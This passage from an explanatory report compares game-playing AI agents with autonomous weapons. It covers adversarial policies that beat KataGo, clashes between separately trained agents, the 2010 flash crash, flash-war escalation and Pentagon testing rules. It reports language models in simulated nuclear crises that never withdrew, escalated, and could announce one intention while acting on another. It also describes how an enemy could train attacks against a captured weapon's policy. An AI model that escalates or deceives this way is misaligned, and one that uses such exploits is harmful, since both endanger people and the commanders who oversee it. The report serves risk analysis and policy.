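| Net-carrying drones | Simulated arena of 32 × 32 × 16 metres | Exact positions and velocities | 4 |

Motion capture tracks markers or shapes with cameras around a room, so it works only where someone has installed the cameras. Outdoors, a drone would have to find its opponent with its own sensors and might lose sight of it behind trees or in glare. The Zurich team names flying by onboard vision as a next step and warns that a camera's limited field of view would leave some opponents unseen.

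Nobody in these contests jammed a radio link, blinded a sensor or released a decoy. During training, the Zurich team added measurement noise and sometimes hid the other drones from the policy, but it did so at random. An enemy would choose the moment when losing sight of an opponent does the most harm. As in Kujur's poker experiments, well-chosen interference could do far more damage than random interference, so a drone that copes well with random sensor failures could still lose to an opponent that causes a few well-timed ones.

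## What happens when two systems trained apart meet?

Two systems trained apart can do badly together even when each is sound on its own. This can happen when some outcome is bad for both sides, as in a military crisis, but not in a two-player zero-sum game where both play an equilibrium strategy. There appears to be no public case of two weapons controlled by learned policies meeting in this way. The evidence comes from game theory, simulated agents, and the stock market, where separately designed trading programs interacted in a crash in 2010.

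### When equilibria can be swapped

A game may have several Nash equilibria, and two sides that train separately may each learn a strategy from a different equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called equilibria interchangeable if every such mismatched pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are always interchangeable.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the players use strategies x and y. The second player wants u to be as low as possible. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then

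u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁).

Each step holds because a player can't gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. A mismatched pair therefore earns the same as a matched pair. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) uses the same comparisons to show that the mismatched pairs are also equilibria.

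A policy near equilibrium is hard to exploit, even for an opponent trained separately. If its exploitability is 0.02, its average score against any opponent is at most 0.02 below the value of the game. But a policy can have a high rating without being near equilibrium, as KataGo showed when it lost to a beginner-level adversary.

The guarantee also fails with three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if a dummy third player receives whatever payoff makes the total zero. The original two players still face the same problem as in the two-player game.

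One of Nash's examples shows what can go wrong in a general-sum game. Two players choose between the same two options, and each earns 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they don't. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use face the same kind of game. It is an equilibrium for everyone to keep left or for everyone to keep right, but a driver who learned to keep left will crash into one who learned to keep right.

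Some general-sum games avoid the problem. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies games in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. Equilibria in these games are interchangeable, but the defender's payoff can still depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses.

### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can press on or yield. The table gives one possible set of payoffs, with the row player's first:

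| | Rival presses | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | −10, −10 | +1, −1 |
| **Yield** | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two armed forces each train a policy for this game against a stand-in that always yields. Each policy learns to press and earns 1 in every training game. When the two policies meet, both press and each loses 10. Both policies are working as trained, because pressing is the best response to a rival that yields, and it is an equilibrium for one side to press while the other yields.

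There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the rival presses with probability p, pressing earns −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p on average, and yielding earns −p. These are equal when p = 0.1, so each side presses 10 per cent of the time. They collide in 1 per cent of games, and each loses 0.1 per game on average.

This makes training very sensitive to the choice of stand-in for the rival. The best response is always to press against a stand-in that presses 8 per cent of the time, but always to yield against one that presses 12 per cent of the time. A small error in guessing the rival's behaviour can therefore turn a fully cautious policy into a fully aggressive one.

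Realistic training might not use a fixed stand-in for the enemy. If a country trains one network for its own side and another for the enemy, one will tend to learn to press and the other to yield. If either outcome is equally likely in each country's simulations, there is a one-in-four chance that both countries' own-side policies will press. If the designers in each country run the training several times and keep the version that scored best for their own side, both policies will almost certainly press.

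Zero-sum scoring can make this worse. OpenAI Five's designers made Dota 2 zero-sum by subtracting the enemy's reward from the agent's. In the game of chicken, the same subtraction changes the payoff for a collision from −10 to 0 and raises the payoff for pressing ahead when the rival yields from 1 to 2. Pressing ahead becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because the two sides' losses in a collision cancel out.

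A military crisis resembles chicken more than Go because two governments can both prefer retreating to going to war, while each would rather the other retreated. Go is zero-sum, so no result is bad for both players. Parts of a war may come closer to Go, such as a ship trying to shoot down a missile. Chicken is also a simplification, since a real crisis involves many moves and gives the two sides time to send signals, which they may misread.

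A shared signal can prevent collisions. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) proposes training agents towards correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a recommendation that it has no reason to disobey. In chicken, a coin toss could decide who presses, so the players would never collide and each would average 0 instead of −0.1. But rival forces would first have to agree to use the same signal.

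### Pairs from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured joint-policy correlation, or how much policies depend on their training partners. They repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced one policy for each player. They then matched every first-player policy with every second-player policy for 100 episodes and added the two players' rewards together. The proportional loss is (D − O) / D, where D is the average total for pairs that trained together and O is the average total for pairs from different runs.

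In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting position. On the smallest map, pairs that trained together scored 30.44 points, while pairs from separate training runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34 per cent. The loss was larger on bigger maps, where the agents could see less of their surroundings.

| Game | Loss after independent training | Loss with the proposed remedy |
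|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching destinations | 2.2% | None |

(For the medium map, the published average scores imply losses of 61 and 13 per cent instead.)

The remedy was a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies, each trained against a mixture of policies from its own level and below. On the largest map, five levels worked almost as well as ten, but with three the loss was 24.6 per cent. The figures in the table are for agents that used the whole mixture. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the top policy, the loss rose to 14.7 per cent on the small map and 27 per cent on the medium one, but fell to 11.8 per cent on the large one. In four of the five games, the remedy also lowered the scores of pairs that had trained together,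 compared with independent training.

Agents lose no points when they are hit in laser tag, so a lower total means that the two agents hit each other less often. They may have learned where their usual partner tended to go and then failed to find an unfamiliar one. Between two armed robots, the same failure would mean less shooting. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can change greatly when separately trained agents meet, but not that it becomes more violent. Rival weapons would probably differ from each other more than these agents did, because the agents were trained with the same algorithm, game and rewards.

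### When strangers get along

Later studies suggest that how agents fare with unfamiliar partners depends on both the task and the partners they trained with. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs succeeded about as often with one another as with their own training partners. Lanes and junctions may have constrained their driving enough that they needed few private conventions. By contrast, *ConventionPlay* (2026) found clusters of compatible and incompatible policies in cooperative games. The Zurich racing policies also crashed far more often when they raced copies of themselves than when they raced their training partners.

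*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compared four procedures over 96,000 episodes of a cooperative task to test whether agents depended on the procedure that had produced their partners. Agents trained with two standard methods, population-based training and fictitious co-play, depended on that procedure in a way that agents trained with deliberately limited partners did not. So a varied population may not prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners if one procedure generated all its members.

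These tasks mostly reward cooperation, but *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict. Agents trained with a mixture of learning partners and simple fixed ones came to cooperate, while those trained with a single learning partner ended up betraying each other. Agents trained against a partner that adapted to them learned to extort it. When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This is a hopeful result for aggressive policies trained apart, but it depends on having enough rounds to adapt, and in a crisis the first encounter may already be a war.

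The recent test closest to a crisis between separately built systems used language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, as in the game of chicken, and each could announce one intention and act on another. In 21 games, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

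Results against the same opponent also changed depending on whether the game had a deadline. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. A developer who had tested only one kind of crisis would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Each model played only one game against a copy of itself, which is too few to show whether meeting a different model made escalation more likely. These were also general-purpose models playing a role, not policies trained to fight.

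### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a report explaining the event that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), whose early analysis contributed to the report, describe it in *The Flash Crash* as an account of how "unrelated trading algorithms" can cascade into a crisis for the whole market.

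According to the official report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The fund had once sold as many contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

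High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the resulting feedback loop. If the traders' activity raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the fund's program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wanted to buy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives official figures for the worst moment, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

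By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Researchers still disagree about the causes. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had worsened it by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. In the final journal version, they emphasise that these traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. They also report that high-frequency traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. On this account, a shortage of buyers was a large part of the problem, and an equally hasty sale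 might have overwhelmed human traders too.

The fund's role is also in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but other researchers found that half its orders did. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of manipulating the E-mini by placing large sell orders and quickly cancelling them, which may have helped start the fall. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

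### From flash crash to flash war

In a flash war, automated systems would escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* uses the 2010 flash crash to argue that military systems could trigger one another in the same way, with each response reasonable on its own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines armed forces that program "red lines" into their drones. In this scenario, one side crosses a line, the other side's automatic response crosses a more serious one, and the exchange grows into a global war.

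An invented example shows how testing could miss this. One force's policy answers each attack with another 1.5 times as strong. Its designers test it against a stand-in that answers with 0.6 times the force it receives. Each full exchange multiplies the violence by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so every simulated clash dies out. The rival builds the same kind of policy and gets the same result. When the two real policies meet, each exchange multiplies the violence by 2.25, and after five exchanges it is about 58 times as great. Governments have time to intervene if an exchange takes a day, but not if it takes a second.

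The crash is good evidence that separately designed programs can together do serious damage within minutes. It is weaker evidence about weapons whose behavior is learned, because the fund's program followed a simple fixed rule and its designers could have foreseen that it would sell regardless of price. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also overstates the case when it reports that the official investigation found high-frequency trading to be the primary driver, since the investigation's report identified the fund's sale as the trigger.

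Markets also had ways to halt trading. The market-wide circuit breakers, which do this after a large fall, did not trigger that day, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The five-second pause worked because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Shares traded in many places, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. This fits the idea that a crisis is easier to stop when all trading happens in one place, though other differences between the two markets may have contributed.

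Unlike a market, a battlefield has no exchange that can halt activity. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges this and proposes a treaty that would build circuit breakers into every country's systems. These would pause attacks when a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, rose too quickly. But an aggressor might keep its attacks just below the threshold, and each side would have to trust the other's weapons to pause. One side can also slow a feedback loop on its own. In the example above, a force that limited its response to 0.6 times the attack would make the violence shrink again, but it would have to accept responding to each attack with a weaker one.

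Investigators of the crash had unusually complete records. The E-mini data identified the buyer and seller in every trade, and Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the SEC also examined data on over 19 billion shares. Even so, the official explanation took almost five months, and parts of it remain in dispute. After a clash between autonomous weapons, each side would hold only its own records and have reasons to keep them secret.

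The only evidence on military escalation comes from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which all five language models tested escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. It adds that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. No real case has been observed, so nobody can say how often two real systems would provoke each other into escalating, or how often their commanders would stop them in time.

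## How far does the comparison with autonomous weapons hold?

The comparison between game-playing agents and autonomous weapons holds best for hidden weaknesses. A learned policy can do well in ordinary tests and still lose to an opponent that has trained against it, and that risk remains in combat. The comparison is weaker on how an enemy would find such a weakness, because an enemy cannot fight the same war over and over, as an agent can replay a game in training. It is also limited because most weapons in use today appear to leave tactics to people or hand-written programs.

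*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A missile that homes in on a ship a person has chosen is only semi-autonomous.

### Six differences between games and combat

Go has the same rules in every game, while weapons, terrain and orders change during a war. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group EFF, warned that battlefields lack "settled rules". A trick that depends on one kind of sensor may stop working when the sensor changes. On balance, though, changing rules make exploits more likely, because a policy will meet more situations that were missing from its training, and an enemy can jam a radio, repaint a vehicle or build a decoy, while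 KataGo's adversary could only place stones or pass.

Combat also has no clear score. A commander may want to destroy a target, spare civilians, save ammunition and avoid a wider war. Designers must turn these aims into one number, and a policy may learn to raise that number in ways the designers did not want. Eckersley's example is a simulated speedboat that went in circles collecting bonus points and never finished its race. Unclear goals make such failures more likely, but they also hinder an enemy looking for weaknesses. When a missile misses, the enemy can't easily tell whether its new decoy caused the miss.

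The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games. No enemy will get that many real battles, so exploits learned only on the battlefield are less likely, though how much less depends on the weapon. Suppose a decoy raises a weapon's miss rate from 20 to 40 per cent. An enemy would need to see about 80 attacks with the decoy and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That could take the whole war if the weapon is one of a few uncrewed fighters, but it could take a day with small drones, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month.

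Armed forces hide what they do, whereas both players in a game of Go can see every move. An enemy may not know what a drone's sensors detected or why it turned, which makes exploits harder to find. Secrecy also makes it harder for the drone's owner to notice when the enemy has found one. An owner who loses ten drones may blame the weather while the enemy keeps using the same exploit.

Unlike Go players, rival forces rarely have the same equipment, so a copy of an agent is a poor stand-in for its enemy. A drone that has trained against copies of itself has had little practice against an enemy that has slower drones and better jammers and is more willing to lose drones. This makes blind spots more likely, and designers can correct them only as far as they can guess the enemy's equipment and tactics.

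Finally, each new game starts afresh, while losses in war, such as a sunken ship, carry over. A commander who suspects a flaw can stop using the weapon, so an exploit may work only a few times. An enemy that expects this has a reason to keep the exploit secret until it can use it against many weapons at once. The lack of a fresh start therefore makes repeated exploitation less likely but a single large failure more likely.

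### What learning does in current weapons

In Ukraine, drones routinely use AI to recognise targets and help with navigation, but people still do most of the other work. According to CSIS, a typical strike with one small drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

A weapon of this kind can have learned blind spots, but they affect what it recognises more than how it fights. Eckersley describes a model turtle with markings that made computer vision systems mistake it for a rifle. Fixed tactics can be predictable too, but an engineer can locate a flawed hand-written rule and change it, whereas nobody could correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings that way.

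Public evidence on weapons with more autonomy is thin and inconsistent. CSIS states that no country has fielded a drone that does everything itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same analysis, CSIS says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that such weapons are not yet in widespread development and that senior US officials have not confirmed whether the United States has any.

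The US is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for them should have an initial capability by October 2027. CSIS wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to many drones. If a learned policy assigned the targets, a single blind spot could misdirect every drone under its control.

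### Training without the enemy's policy

An armed force can run a league like AlphaStar's in a simulator so that its engineers can fix weaknesses before a war. But the league can include only policies based on guesses about the enemy's equipment and aims, not the policy the enemy will use.

A thorough search can still leave a force exposed. Suppose a policy has 20 weaknesses, and the force's exploiters have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If the enemy has an even chance of finding each weakness they miss, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

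These figures assume that the two searches are independent. An enemy that searched in the same way would tend to miss the same weaknesses, so the danger is greater when its methods differ. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo still lost to an adversary it had not trained against.

### A captured weapon as a practice target

A captured weapon lets the enemy train against the real policy. If the enemy's engineers can copy the neural network, they can run it in a simulator as often as they like. They don't need to understand its weights. KataGo's attackers succeeded by observing only the network's outputs. If the engineers can't copy the network, they have to test the physical weapon, which allows far fewer trials. They could also use those trials to build an imitation of the network. Eckersley describes a similar attack on classification systems, in which the attacker learns a system's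 internal structure by testing it repeatedly.

There appears to be no public account of an armed force training an adversarial policy against a captured weapon. But a force that loses thousands of drones should expect the enemy to recover some in working order, and a trick that beats one drone should work on others with the same policy. Eckersley similarly warns that a hacker who can take over one drone may be able to take over all that share its code.

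In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) warns that weapons of the same type could all fail at once, and lists enemy manipulation among the possible causes. He judges the danger by how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it. If a deceived weapon attacked a wrong target every 10 seconds and its operator took two minutes to stop it, it would make 12 wrong attacks, and 50 weapons with the same flaw would make 600.

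### Four defences and their costs

**Frequent updates** can defeat an attack that has become tuned to one version of a policy, as the passing attack on KataGo did, but they don't stop an attack that exploits a flaw the update leaves in place. Each update also needs testing. Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to check that a change has not damaged critical safety features, and a substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service adds that changes caused by machine learning require new tests, which would make it hard to field a weapon that keeps learning during a war.

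Varied policies would limit what the enemy learns from one captured drone. If a force divided its drones equally among five policies, a trick that beat only one policy would fail against 80 per cent of the drones. A trick would work much more widely if it exploited a blind spot that the policies shared, as several Go programs did. Engineers would have five policies to test, and drones with different policies might collide, as the Zurich racing policies did when researchers changed their partners. Operators would also find the drones harder to predict, and Scharre thinks effective control requires both prediction and the ability to step in when something goes wrong.

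**Restricted access** makes the policy harder to copy. Designers can encrypt it or have the weapon erase it when someone opens the case, and the directive calls for appropriate protection against tampering. A force could also keep its best policy in reserve until a war starts. But fewer outsiders can then look for flaws, and engineers get no combat data on a policy while it is in reserve. Eckersley recommends publishing research on robustness, even though rivals would benefit, because a rival's unpredictable weapons are dangerous to everyone.

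**Fallback rules** limit the damage when a policy fails. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, the directive requires it to stop or get further instructions from its operator. Limits like these are useful because they don't depend on the policy's own confidence, which can be misleading. KataGo often predicted a win until one move before it lost its ring, so a rule that triggered only when the network's confidence was low would often have triggered too late.

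The enemy can also trigger a fallback deliberately, for example by jamming the link to the operator so that the weapon aborts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. A delay would give people more time to prevent mistakes, but it would be most dangerous in defence against missiles, where a few seconds can decide the outcome.

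### Where the policy arguments differ

Eckersley concluded in 2018 that armed forces should not deploy reinforcement-learning systems without major breakthroughs in reliability. He thought the greatest risk came from interactions between rival automated systems, which is the concern behind the idea of a flash war. He recommended using AI for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity in the meantime.

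Later evidence supports only part of his case. Learned policies have flown real fighter jets and racing drones, which weakens his claim that they are unsuited to complex tasks in the physical world. But he also expected their abilities to continue to exceed their reliability, and KataGo's repeated defeats fit that prediction well.

Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions. He accepts that it could lawfully attack military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea. But he worries that complex systems will eventually have accidents however well engineers test them, and he thinks the damage is smaller when a person approves each attack. He therefore prefers to combine people and machines wherever possible.

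Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even to a weapon that no opponent could exploit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that governments will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. A 2023 taxonomy from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, separates technical risks from risks to international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. Better training could reduce the technical risks without doing much about the security risks.

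The defence writer Michael Klare has warned that drones in a swarm could jointly adopt tactics that nobody programmed. The hiders in the hide-and-seek experiment learned to divide up the work of building forts without instructions, which shows that such teamwork is possible. But they had trained together for millions of games, and a swarm that follows fixed rules would have less room to invent tactics.

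Defenders of autonomy reply that people make mistakes too. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may be true on average but false against an enemy that has found a blind spot. Suppose people choose a wrong target in 5 per cent of attacks and a machine does so in 1 per cent, but one trick fools the machine 90 per cent of the time. The machine will make more mistakes than people if the enemy uses the trick in more than about 4.5 per cent of attacks. Enemies deceive people too, but soldiers don't all have the same blind spot.

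CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from combat while others deliberate. It recommends that US forces experiment in their own exercises and study how their systems fail. This would expose some weaknesses without risking a battle, though the opponents would be friendly forces.

The argument sharpened in 2026, after the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical for defence but called frontier AI "simply not reliable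 enough" to power fully autonomous ones. He was referring to general-purpose models, not policies trained specifically to fight, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use general-purpose models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Can testing satisfy Directive 3000.09?

The 2023 directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse unexpected emergent behaviour. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing rules still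 apply.

The directive does not define an adaptive adversary or set a pass mark. A group of pilots who change tactics between exercises might be enough. A stricter test would freeze the weapon's policy and train several attackers to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo. Known methods could help with several of the requirements:

| Requirement | Possible test | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
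| Works against adaptive adversaries | Train new attackers against the frozen policy | Whether a different attacker would do better |
| Analysis of emergent behaviour | Run the policy against many kinds of opponent | How it would behave against the enemy's policy |
| Rapid reprogramming | Find an attack, retrain the policy and time the repair | Whether the repair stops variations of the attack |
| Safety after changes | Repeat earlier tests and attacks on the new version | Whether the change created a new weakness |

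These methods could meet the requirement as written, because it asks for sufficient confidence rather than proof. They could not establish that a policy is safe from every adaptive adversary, since a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. Repeating ordinary trials doesn't solve this problem. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 per cent, but they learn very little about an attack that was not in the trials.

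A more useful result would give attackers' success rates for different amounts of computation and different levels of access to the policy. Commanders could then judge which enemies had the means to carry out the attack. Testers would also have to repeat the best attacks on real hardware, and include human attackers who might try things the simulator doesn't allow.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. US Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update in a letter to the defense secretary and asked how the department would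 reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

Congress may put the testing requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft from June keeps the language on adaptive adversaries. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help engineers notice when an enemy had found a repeatable trick. But the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would check the weapons.

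Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly the Defense Department applies its current rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. The public therefore can't tell whether any of those weapons has faced an attacker trained to beat it.
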